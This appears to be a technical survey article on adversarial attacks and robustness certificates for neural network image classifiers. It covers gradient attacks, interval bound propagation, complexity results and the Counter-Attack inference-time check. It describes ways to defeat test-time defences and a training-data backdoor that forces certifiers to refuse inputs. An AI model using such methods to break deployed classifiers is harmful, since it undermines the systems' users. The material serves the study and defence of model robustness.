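# Adversarial attacks as evidence in certifying the robustness of neural networks

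## What do an attack and a certificate each say about a network?

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to a machine-learning model's input that will make the model err. The model is usually a neural network. A robustness certificate is a justified statement that no change up to a given size can make the model err. According to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. Many defences followed, but their inventors often tested them only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. These failures explain the interest in certificates, and they raise the question of what attacks can still contribute when the aim is proof.

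### Classifiers, distances and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights. They don't change afterwards, so robustness is a question about a fixed, fully known function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "car". The claim that changing an arbitrary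 pixel does not alter that label is a mathematical statement, either true or false for that network and photograph.

"Small change" needs a measure, and the usual measures are norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all pixels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The set of all inputs within the budget is the norm ball around the original input x:

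$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The remaining definitions follow Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. An adversarial example for x is a point x′ in this ball with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. The classifier is locally robust at x if the ball contains no such point. The decision boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the class:

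$$d^*_p(x)=\min\{\|x'-x\|_p : f(x')\neq f(x)\}$$

A network is therefore locally robust at x for every ε below d\* and for no ε from d\* upward. These definitions compare the network's output with its own output on x. Many papers compare it with the correct label instead. The two versions differ on inputs that the network misclassifies, because its output can stay the same near x and still be wrong. Norm balls only approximate the set of images a person would regard as the same picture, and Marro and Lombardi defend them only for sufficiently small ε.

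### How a gradient attack works

Most attacks on images follow the gradient. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on input x with label y, and its gradient with respect to x lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and training, repeats one update:

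$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the edge of that range. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball, then restarts from several others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

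PGD searches within a given budget, while other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the class. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack also yields a distance if one reruns it at different budgets and keeps the smallest at which it succeeds. An attack is exact if it provably returns the nearest adversarial example or, with a fixed budget, if it succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists within that budget. All other attacks, including PGD, are heuristic.

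### What success and failure prove

Suppose an attack returns a point x′ that the network puts in a different class from x. Anyone can check this by running the network once on x′ and measuring the distance ‖x′ − x‖. The network is then not locally robust at any ε equal to or greater than that distance, so d\* is at most ‖x′ − x‖. This holds however crude the search was, and a better attack can only lower this upper bound.

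A failed attack does not prove local robustness, which is a claim about every point in the ball. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a small network and a handwritten "eight" on which PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no adversarial perturbation at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that turned the eight into a "two". PGD had evaluated roughly two thousand points in a space with one dimension per pixel, so missing one is not very surprising. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the general point that after an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed inside the same ball.

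The best case for trusting PGD comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. As they acknowledge, the ball could still contain an isolated adversarial example that gradients do not lead to. Gradients can also be useless over the whole ball, a condition called gradient masking, and then even a long search reveals almost nothing. So a failed heuristic attack proves nothing about d\*, although a failed exact attack proves that the network is robust at the budget in question.

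Heuristic attacks are used because exact methods can require too much computation. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

### Bounds from below

A proof of robustness has to cover all points of the ball at once, and the usual way to do this goes through the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, define the worst margin within the budget as

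$$M(y,y')=\min_{x'\in B_p(x,\varepsilon)}\big[f_y(x')-f_{y'}(x')\big]$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class y and $f_{y'}$ that of a rival y′. If M is positive for every rival, no point in the ball changes the class. Computing M exactly runs into the same hardness as an exact attack. But a program can settle for a number that is guaranteed to be no larger than M, and if that number is positive then M is too. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points, and the margin at any point of the ball is at least M. Attacks therefore approach M from above and verifiers approach it from below.

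A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property such as local robustness. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a refutation. Sound but incomplete verifiers work with a set of possible network outputs that is larger than the real one, so they sometimes fail to prove robustness for inputs that are robust. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier that works with the exact set, and they point out that it behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit. They also note that a solver for fixed budgets can find d\* by binary search. With an incomplete verifier, the same search gives a lower bound on d\*, a radius up to which the network is certainly robust. The gap between this radius and d\* is hard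 to control. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the radius that a complete one certifies.

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation, about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is guaranteed to contain it and pushes the intervals through the layers. In the rules Gowal and colleagues give, a layer Wz + b changes the centre μ of the intervals to Wμ + b and their half-width r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing function such as ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval.

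### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Its margin in favour of A is

$$m(x)=0.8-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

and it outputs A when m is positive and B otherwise. The original input is 0, where m = 0.8. For any x, one of the two ReLU terms is zero and the other equals |x|, so m(x) = 0.8 − |x|. The class changes at x = 0.8 and at x = −0.8, and the decision boundary distance is exactly 0.8.

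When the input ranges over [−r, r], so do the values entering the two ReLUs, x and −x. By the interval rules, each ReLU's output lies in [0, r], with centre r/2 and half-width r/2. The output layer subtracts both from 0.8, which gives a centre of 0.8 − r and a half-width of r, hence m ≥ 0.8 − 2r. This bound is positive only for r below 0.4, so it is correct but certifies just half of the true distance. It falls short because it treats the two hidden units as independent and allows both to equal r at once, which would require x = r and x = −r together. Splitting the input range at zero and bounding each half separately certifies the full distance of 0.8. Branch-and-bound verifiers repeatedly make splits of this kind.

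A gradient attack on the same network with budget 1, starting at x = 0.1 with step size 0.25, moves to 0.35, then 0.60, then 0.85, where it stops because the margin is −0.05 and the class is B. If it had started at exactly 0, it would not have moved, because common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. The attack would then have failed even though the network has adversarial examples well inside the budget.

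Someone who knows only the two results, a certified radius of 0.4 and an adversarial example at 0.85, knows that d\* lies between them. For particular budgets this means:

| Budget ε | Interval bound 0.8 − 2ε | Adversarial example at 0.85 | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20: certified | outside the budget | robust |
| 0.60 | −0.40: no conclusion | outside the budget | robust |
| 0.82 | −0.84: no conclusion | outside the budget | not robust |
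| 0.90 | −1.00: no conclusion | inside the budget: refuted | not robust |

The evidence is the same at 0.60 and 0.82, even though the true answer differs. Only a tighter bound or a better attack can distinguish the two cases.

### Proof, probability and estimate

People use the word "certificate" for claims of different strengths. The interval bound above is a deterministic proof, so the claim holds without exception if the verifier is sound and the program is correct.

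A probabilistic guarantee allows a small, stated chance of error. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a method must decline to certify a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α, for instance 99.9%. The randomness comes from the method and does not depend on the input. At 99.9%, 10,000 certificates could include around ten false ones. The main example is randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by the most likely output under random noise. Its guarantee holds for this smoothed classifier, not for the underlying network.

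An empirical estimate has no such error bound, even when its calculation closely resembles a proof, as with CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018. Dividing the margin at x by a known cap on how fast the margin can change (a Lipschitz constant) gives a sound lower bound on the distance. In the toy network the cap is 1, so the bound is 0.8/1 = 0.8, which is the true distance. CLEVER replaces the cap with a statistical estimate from gradients at randomly sampled points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) put a staircase function in front of a network to round its input to 255 levels. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although its adversarial examples have hardly moved. Because CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, Goodfellow also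 replaces the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps, which random samples almost never hit. He concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A robustness figure based on failed attacks is an estimate in the same sense.

### From one input to a test set

Papers usually report robustness as a percentage of test inputs. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which it is locally robust. Accuracy under attack is at least as high, because it counts every input on which the attack failed as robust. Mądry and colleagues report 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so their network's robust accuracy is at most 46%. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly and proved robust. If the proofs are deterministic, it cannot exceed robust accuracy, because it counts every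 undecided input as not robust. For example, when Gowal and colleagues' solver runs out of time and a bound that takes less computation also fails, they count the image as attackable.

The bounds from attacks and certificates sometimes coincide. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a proof of robustness for all the others, so its robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. More often a gap remains. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared PGD with verifiers based on linear programming on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on the attack's outputs), the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For networks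 trained to be easy to certify, it was less than 1.5 times the certified radius.

The size of the gap alone does not show which of the two bounds is loose. In the toy network, the bounds differ by a factor of about 2.1, nearly all of it because the verifier's bound is loose. A wide gap can also result from how a network was trained. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time, even though these networks hold up well against attacks.

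## Can a classifier check each input by attacking it?

A user cannot tell from a robustness figure for a test set whether the network's answer on the next photograph is stable. One way to find out is to attack the photograph when it arrives and distrust the answer if a small change alters the class. Marro and Lombardi propose this check, which they call Counter-Attack. They came to it through theorems about how hard it is to attack a network, certify it and make it robust, and they base their case for the check partly on those theorems.

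### Attacking is NP-complete and certifying is coNP-complete

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε of x is in NP because the adversarial example serves as the evidence. The problem is also NP-complete, as the previous section mentioned, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

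Certifying an input means proving that it has no adversarial example. This problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every false claim has a short refutation. Here the refutation is an adversarial example, which one run of the network can confirm. But unless NP equals coNP, which complexity theorists generally doubt, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness, so a certificate can take a very long computation.

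Marro and Lombardi build on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They show that the problem is still NP-hard in the special case of adversarial attacks, for every $\ell_p$ norm and whether the attacker wants any wrong class or a particular one. They assume that all inputs have a fixed number of bits, as images and floating-point numbers do.

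### The reduction from 3-SAT

The hardness proof translates every instance of 3-SAT into an attack problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with OR. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true.

For a formula with n variables, the network has n inputs. The original input is the centre point (1/2, ..., 1/2) and the budget is 1/2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the ball is the cube $[0,1]^n$. A coordinate above 1/2 stands for "true" and any other coordinate for "false", so every assignment of truth values is represented by at least one point in the cube.

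The network must now evaluate the formula, and ReLUs are enough for that. Let μ be the smallest gap between two numbers that the input format can represent. The function

$$\mathrm{step}(z)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\mu)}{\mu}$$

is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 for every larger representable z. Applied to $x_i-1/2$, it gives the truth value of variable i. For truth values a and b, negation is 1 − a, AND is step(a + b − 1) and OR is step(a + b). With these pieces one can wire up any formula as a network whose size grows only polynomially with the formula.

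The network returns class 1 if the formula is true at x and x is not the centre, and class 0 otherwise. The exception is needed because the centre encodes "all false". Without it, a formula satisfied by that assignment would put the centre in class 1, and an attack would have to find an assignment that fails the formula. The exception keeps the centre in class 0, while other points such as (0, ..., 0) still encode the all-false assignment. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

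For the formula (v₁ OR v₂ OR v₃) AND (NOT v₁ OR NOT v₂ OR v₃), the point (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) encodes true, false, false. The first clause holds because v₁ is true and the second because v₂ is false, so the network puts the point in class 1. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance from the centre is 0.4, which makes it an adversarial example. If a formula had no solution, the network would return class 0 on the entire cube, and certifying the centre would prove that the formula has no solution.

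### Finding robust parameters is a level harder

An attacker takes the network as given, while a defender who trains one has to choose its parameters θ. Marro and Lombardi ask how hard it is to find parameters that make a network robust on a single input x. In logical form the question is whether there is a setting such that for all nearby inputs the class stays the same:

$$\exists\,\theta:\ v(\theta)=1\ \wedge\ \forall x'\in B_p(x,\varepsilon):\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

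Here v is a quick test of whether θ is an allowed setting. (The paper prints "implies" in place of "and", which would let any forbidden setting count as a solution, but the proof relies on "and".) Questions of the form "there is a setting such that for all inputs" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^P$. There is no known fast way to solve the hardest of them, even with a machine that answers every NP question instantly. Finding robust parameters is complete for this level. The proof again starts from a formula, but now encodes one group of its variables in the parameters and the other in the inputs. A setting of the parameters is robust exactly when no choice of inputs makes the formula true.

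Robust training is strictly harder than attacking if the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct, which is a standard conjecture that generalises P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

As an explanation, the theorem is suggestive at best. A network with free weights can easily be made robust by setting the last layer's weights to zero, which makes the output the same everywhere. Such a network would be useless, but the theorem has no accuracy requirement. In the proof, the test v excludes the constant network by allowing only zeros and ones in a circuit that is otherwise fixed. The theorem captures the nesting of one search inside another, which also occurs in adversarial training, but its setting still differs from training in practice. The paper also lists advantages of the attacker that have no formal theory yet. An attacker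 can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, whereas a defender has to protect a large part of the input space without giving up much accuracy. These advantages alone could account for many of the failures.

### How much the worst case matters

All these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs are logic circuits written in ReLUs, and Marro and Lombardi chose them without regard to how likely training is to produce them. Restricted classes of models can be much easier to check. The paper cites a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues (2019) that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example for classifiers based on degree-2 polynomials. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST result shows that a solver can sometimes determine whether a real network is robust at every image in a test set.

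According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), exact verification stays hard even when a little random noise is added to the network's parameters. The simplex algorithm for linear programming, by contrast, is usually fast despite its bad worst case, roughly because a little noise removes the hard cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise offers no general way to avoid the hardness of verification. Avoiding it would require very specific assumptions about the network's structure, so that the network is linear on only a small number of regions and a program can list them easily.

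In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c > 0. Attacking is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation does not prove them false.

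### Counter-Attack and its guarantee

The hardness of robust training applies to defenders who must fix everything before the inputs arrive. Marro and Lombardi therefore move part of the defence to inference time, the moment when the network classifies a new input. Counter-Attack runs an attack a on each incoming input x and returns

$$f_{CA}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \|a(x)-x\|_p>\varepsilon\\ \text{flag} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

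where a(x) is the adversarial example that the attack finds. A flagged input goes to a slower but more robust model, such as a human, or the system rejects it.

Suppose the attack is exact. Let x be a legitimate input, and suppose an adversary changes it to some x′ within ε that the network puts in a different class. The system receives only x′. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′, and because the two have different classes, x is an adversarial example for x′. An exact attack on x′ finds x or something closer, so Counter-Attack flags x′. Therefore, no change of size ε or less can turn a correct class into a wrong one without being flagged.

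The published theorem mistakenly states that attacks with radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail, and the corollary on other norms repeats the error. The proofs cover attacks within ε, as above. Read literally, the printed version would guarantee protection against arbitrarily large changes, which is false.

The toy network from the previous section outputs A when |x| is below 0.8 and B otherwise. With an exact check at ε = 0.3, the system answers A for |x| below 0.5, answers B for |x| of at least 1.1, and flags every input in between.

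| Input x | Network's class | Output with the check | Smallest change that forces a flag | Smallest change that gets the other class accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | A | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | A | A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | A | flag | none needed | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | B | flag | none needed | just over 0.4 |
| 1.2 | B | B | just over 0.1 | just over 0.7 |

Every entry in the last column exceeds 0.3, as the guarantee requires.

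The guarantee extends to other norms, though sometimes with a smaller radius. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ lengths of a change are never smaller than its $\ell_\infty$ length, so a check in the $\ell_\infty$ norm at ε also stops $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks within ε. However, a check in the $\ell_2$ norm at ε stops $\ell_\infty$ attacks only within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ for inputs with n entries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the square root of 784 is 28, so an $\ell_2$ check at 1.4 protects against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.05.

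For some kinds of change, the symmetry fails and the check needs adjusting. If an adversary may insert words into a text but not delete any, the original text can't be reached by inserting words into the altered one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, therefore search the "inverse ball", the set of originals from which the received input could have come. For insertions, this means searching the texts that can be made by deleting words from the received input.

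An accepted answer can also be stable but wrong. To certify correctness, a system would need the true label at inference time, and no current approach comes close to that, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification.

### Changes larger than ε

An adversary with a larger budget ε′ has to find a point that is in a wrong class and far enough from the boundary to pass the check. Formally, there must be an x′ within ε′ of x that is in a wrong class, such that for all x″ within ε of x′, the class is the same as at x′. This is the "there is, such that for all" pattern again, and Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a point exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

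The proof for the $\ell_\infty$ norm encodes two truth values in each coordinate. The half of [0, 1] containing the coordinate sets a variable from the first group, and the quarter within that half sets a variable from the second. The check's radius is between 1/4 and 1/2, so changes from a corner of the cube can reach both quarters of the same half but never the other half. The check therefore covers every assignment to the second group while the first group stays fixed. To get past it, the adversary must find values for the first group under which no values of the second make the formula true.

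The exact check therefore reverses the asymmetry. Running it is an NP-level problem, and defeating it beyond ε is one level higher. Another theorem in the paper shows that attacking a classifier is never more than one level above running it, so no defence can achieve a bigger gap on this scale.

This is again a worst-case result, and Marro and Lombardi expect that fooling Counter-Attack is easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε. An adversary can run ordinary PGD and continue past the boundary. Oddly, the adversary in the proof for the $\ell_\infty$ norm always starts from an input that Counter-Attack would have flagged anyway, because the centre of the cube is in class 1 and the point (1/4, ..., 1/4), which lies inside the check's radius, is in class 0.

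It had to be so in that construction, because inputs that pass the check have stronger protection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) had already described the same construction and proved its properties with a midpoint argument. Suppose the system accepts x with class A and x′ with a different class B, and the two are at most 2ε apart. The midpoint is within ε of both. It must have class A because x passed the check, and class B because x′ passed, which is impossible. So no change of size 2ε or less can turn an accepted input into one accepted with a different class. The argument needs the midpoint to be a valid input, but for ordinary images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of a whole number of brightness steps, a midpoint rounded to valid pixel values is still within ε of both inputs. In the toy example, an adversary starting from an accepted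 input needs a change of 1.0, 0.7 or just over 0.7, always more than 0.6.

### The price of flagging

The check flags every legitimate input within ε of the decision boundary, including those that the network classifies correctly. Tramèr notes that the system's accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the network's robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks, so a system using an exact check at the same budget would accept and correctly classify at most 46% of the test images. It would send the rest to the fallback, except those it accepts but misclassifies.

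Flagging inputs is not an easy way around the difficulty of building robust classifiers. Tramèr also proves the converse, that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that has no reject option and is equally robust at ε/2. This classifier searches for a nearby input that the detector does not reject and copies its label. The search is far too slow to use, but the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which none of the papers had claimed. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. Counter-Attack is consistent with this equivalence because it adds no robustness to the network. It only identifies the inputs on which the network is already robust, so it would flag every input to a network that is fragile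 everywhere. Marro and Lombardi accordingly present it as a complement to robust training.

An adversary can also try to get an accepted input flagged by pushing it to within ε of the boundary. An adversary with budget δ can do this whenever the input's decision boundary distance is at most ε + δ. In the toy example, a change of 0.1 is enough to make the system refuse the input 0.4. If the adversary's budget equals ε, only inputs with a distance above 2ε keep their answer under every attack, whereas a distance above ε would be enough without the check. Counter-Attack therefore makes the system easier to disrupt where a refusal is as harmful as an error.

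Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied how an adversary can force refusals in systems that certify each prediction and use a fallback when certification fails. Their adversary tampers with training, either directly or by adding poisoned examples to the data, so that a secret trigger pattern later causes certification to fail. With 1% poisoned data, the share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust fell by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect. The guarantees still held, since a sound certifier never certifies a fragile input, but the fallback had to handle most of the inputs. The certifiers they tested compute bounds rather than run exact attacks, but a backdoor that moves triggered inputs close to the decision boundary would also make an exact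 check refuse them, because those inputs really would be fragile. Unlike this attack, simply pushing an input towards the boundary requires no access to training, but it only works on inputs that are already fairly close.

Running time is also a problem. Marro and Lombardi used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to find nearest adversarial examples for about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, on nine small networks per dataset with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. Together with the heuristic attacks and test runs, this took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour for each pair of image and network. The solver had up to two hours for its main run on each image, but on average it failed to establish the exact distance for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples. For one CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 56%. Finding networks that were reasonably accurate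 and still manageable for the solver took about four months.

Counter-Attack needs less than this because it only has to determine whether the distance exceeds ε, and the solver can stop as soon as that is clear. But running time is a problem for other exact tools too. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still attributes complete verifiers' difficulty with deep networks to exponential running time, and proposes analysing several inputs together to save time. A system that answers requests one at a time would have to collect a batch before it could benefit. Timeouts also affect security. For the guarantee to hold, the system must flag any input on which the solver runs out of time, and an adversary could look for inputs that slow the solver down.

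### Replacing the exact attack with a heuristic one

A heuristic attack such as PGD makes the check fast enough for large networks, but the check can then miss fragile inputs because the attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. It still never flags a robust input, since a successful attack within ε proves that the input is fragile. A check that uses a sound lower bound on the distance never accepts a fragile input, but it can flag robust ones. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two. A quick attack can flag many fragile inputs and a quick bound can accept many robust ones, so only the undecided inputs need to be sent to an exact solver or flagged as a precaution.

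The proof above fails if the defender has only a heuristic attack, because that attack may not find the original x, even though x is still an adversarial example for the altered input x′. The adversary chooses x′, so anyone who knows which attack the defender runs can look for wrongly classified inputs on which it fails. The toy network has such an input at 0, where PGD without a random start gets stuck, so a check with ε = 1 would accept that input. A random start fixes this example, but in a real network an adversary can search thousands of dimensions for others.

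The computational protection also disappears. If the defender's attack runs in polynomial time and uses no randomness, the network and the check together are a polynomial-time classifier with one extra output. Attacking such a classifier is in NP by Marro and Lombardi's own theorem. The reversed asymmetry holds only for the exact version, which is too slow for most uses.

In the paper's experiments on small networks, heuristic attacks found distances that averaged only a few per cent above the exact ones, and Marro and Lombardi propose correcting for the difference. But they measured it on ordinary test images. The error could be much larger on inputs that an adversary has chosen to defeat the check, which are the inputs a defence has to get right.

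### The record of other inference-time defences

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine of the many defences that do extra work on each input. Some "purify" the input before the network sees it, and others adjust the network's parameters or internal activations to the input. They built an attack suited to each defence's mechanism. None of the nine significantly improved on the best ordinary networks, and the accuracy under attack reported in the original papers was too high for all nine. The table gives five of the results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the same network's accuracy under attack without the defence.

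| Extra step for each input | Running time against the plain network | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-examination | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 PGD steps against all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Stabilising layer based on a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Purification with a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
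| Purification with a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Noise removal with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

One defence raised an unprotected network from 0% to 33.7%, but a robustly trained network does better in a fraction of the running time.

The defence in the first row, by Wu and colleagues, is the most similar to Counter-Attack. It also runs PGD on each incoming image, with the same budget as the adversary, but it then classifies the altered image instead of drawing a conclusion from the attack. Wu and colleagues expected the extra steps to move an adversarial image out of its wrong class, because such an image has steep gradients towards other classes, and to leave a normal image in its class. They tested the defence mainly with adversarial examples made against the network without it. Croce and colleagues used gradients, averaged over the defence's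 random starts, to attack a shortened version of the defence, and then tested the resulting images on the full version. They found that the defence gave no clear improvement on any of three networks and made one of them worse.

These results don't count against Counter-Attack with an exact attack, because the symmetry argument proves that no adversary within ε can get past the check, however well the attack suits the defence. The nine defences have no such proof, and they return a class for every input instead of rejecting some. The results are a serious warning about the heuristic version, though they don't test it directly. It too relies on an imperfect search that the adversary can study, and by the standard of Croce and colleagues its robustness would be unknown until someone had attacked the network and the check together.

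Their results also weaken one of Marro and Lombardi's arguments. Marro and Lombardi cite these broken defences as part of their evidence that training-time defences are at a structural disadvantage, but all nine operate at inference time. The same list includes detectors and purifiers, which also act on each input as it arrives. The failed defences all lacked a proof. Moving a defence to inference time doesn't seem to help much unless the check it runs is exact or at least sound.

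### Checking each input with a bound

Other systems also check every input, but they compute a sound bound instead of searching for an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* covers ten years of networks built so that a simple formula gives a certified radius for any input. The formula is the Lipschitz bound from the previous section, which takes almost no time to compute once the Lipschitz constant is known. However, a network with small margins gets tiny radii, so it is certifiable without being robust. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a checker of this type and verified the program with a proof tool. They did this because an earlier certifier approved, at every ε, any input whose class scores were all equal, and an adversary could find such inputs by gradient descent.

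Zargarbashi and colleagues relax the guarantee to save time. Randomized smoothing needs around 2,000 runs of the network to certify one image. They replace the certification with a simple test, such as whether the top class score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs so that the system accepts a flipped prediction on at most a chosen share of future inputs, say 5%. On ImageNet photographs, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14, the full method certified 70% of the images with 2,000 runs each. The quick test approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to pick the label. Running the full method on the images the quick test rejected raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

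This guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for any particular one. It covers every perturbation within the radius, but it assumes that the clean inputs come from the same source as the sample. An adversary who can also choose which clean images to alter could pick the few for which the quick test is wrong. Exact Counter-Attack avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for each input separately.

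## How close do attacks come to the true distance?

The distance that an attack finds is never smaller than the decision boundary distance d\*. A heuristic attack can replace an exact one only if the difference between these distances is small or at least predictable. Measuring the difference requires knowing d\*, so the comparisons come from networks small enough for an exact solver.

### Ten digits, nine wrong classes each

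Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the Carlini & Wagner attack, which one of them had co-invented. It looks for a nearby input in a chosen wrong class t by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class i. The second term is positive as long as some other class outscores t, and the constant c sets how much that matters compared with distance.

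They used Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, to find the exact distance. Given a distance δ, Reluplex either proves that class t does not occur within δ of x or returns an input where it does. They started with the interval from zero to the attack's distance and halved it repeatedly until it was shorter than 0.001. For an attack distance of 0.042, this takes about six Reluplex runs.

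Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They ran one search for each of the nine wrong classes for each of ten images, for a total of 90 searches. They repeated these searches in a second norm and on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished, and its last column averages the gap over individual searches.

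| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
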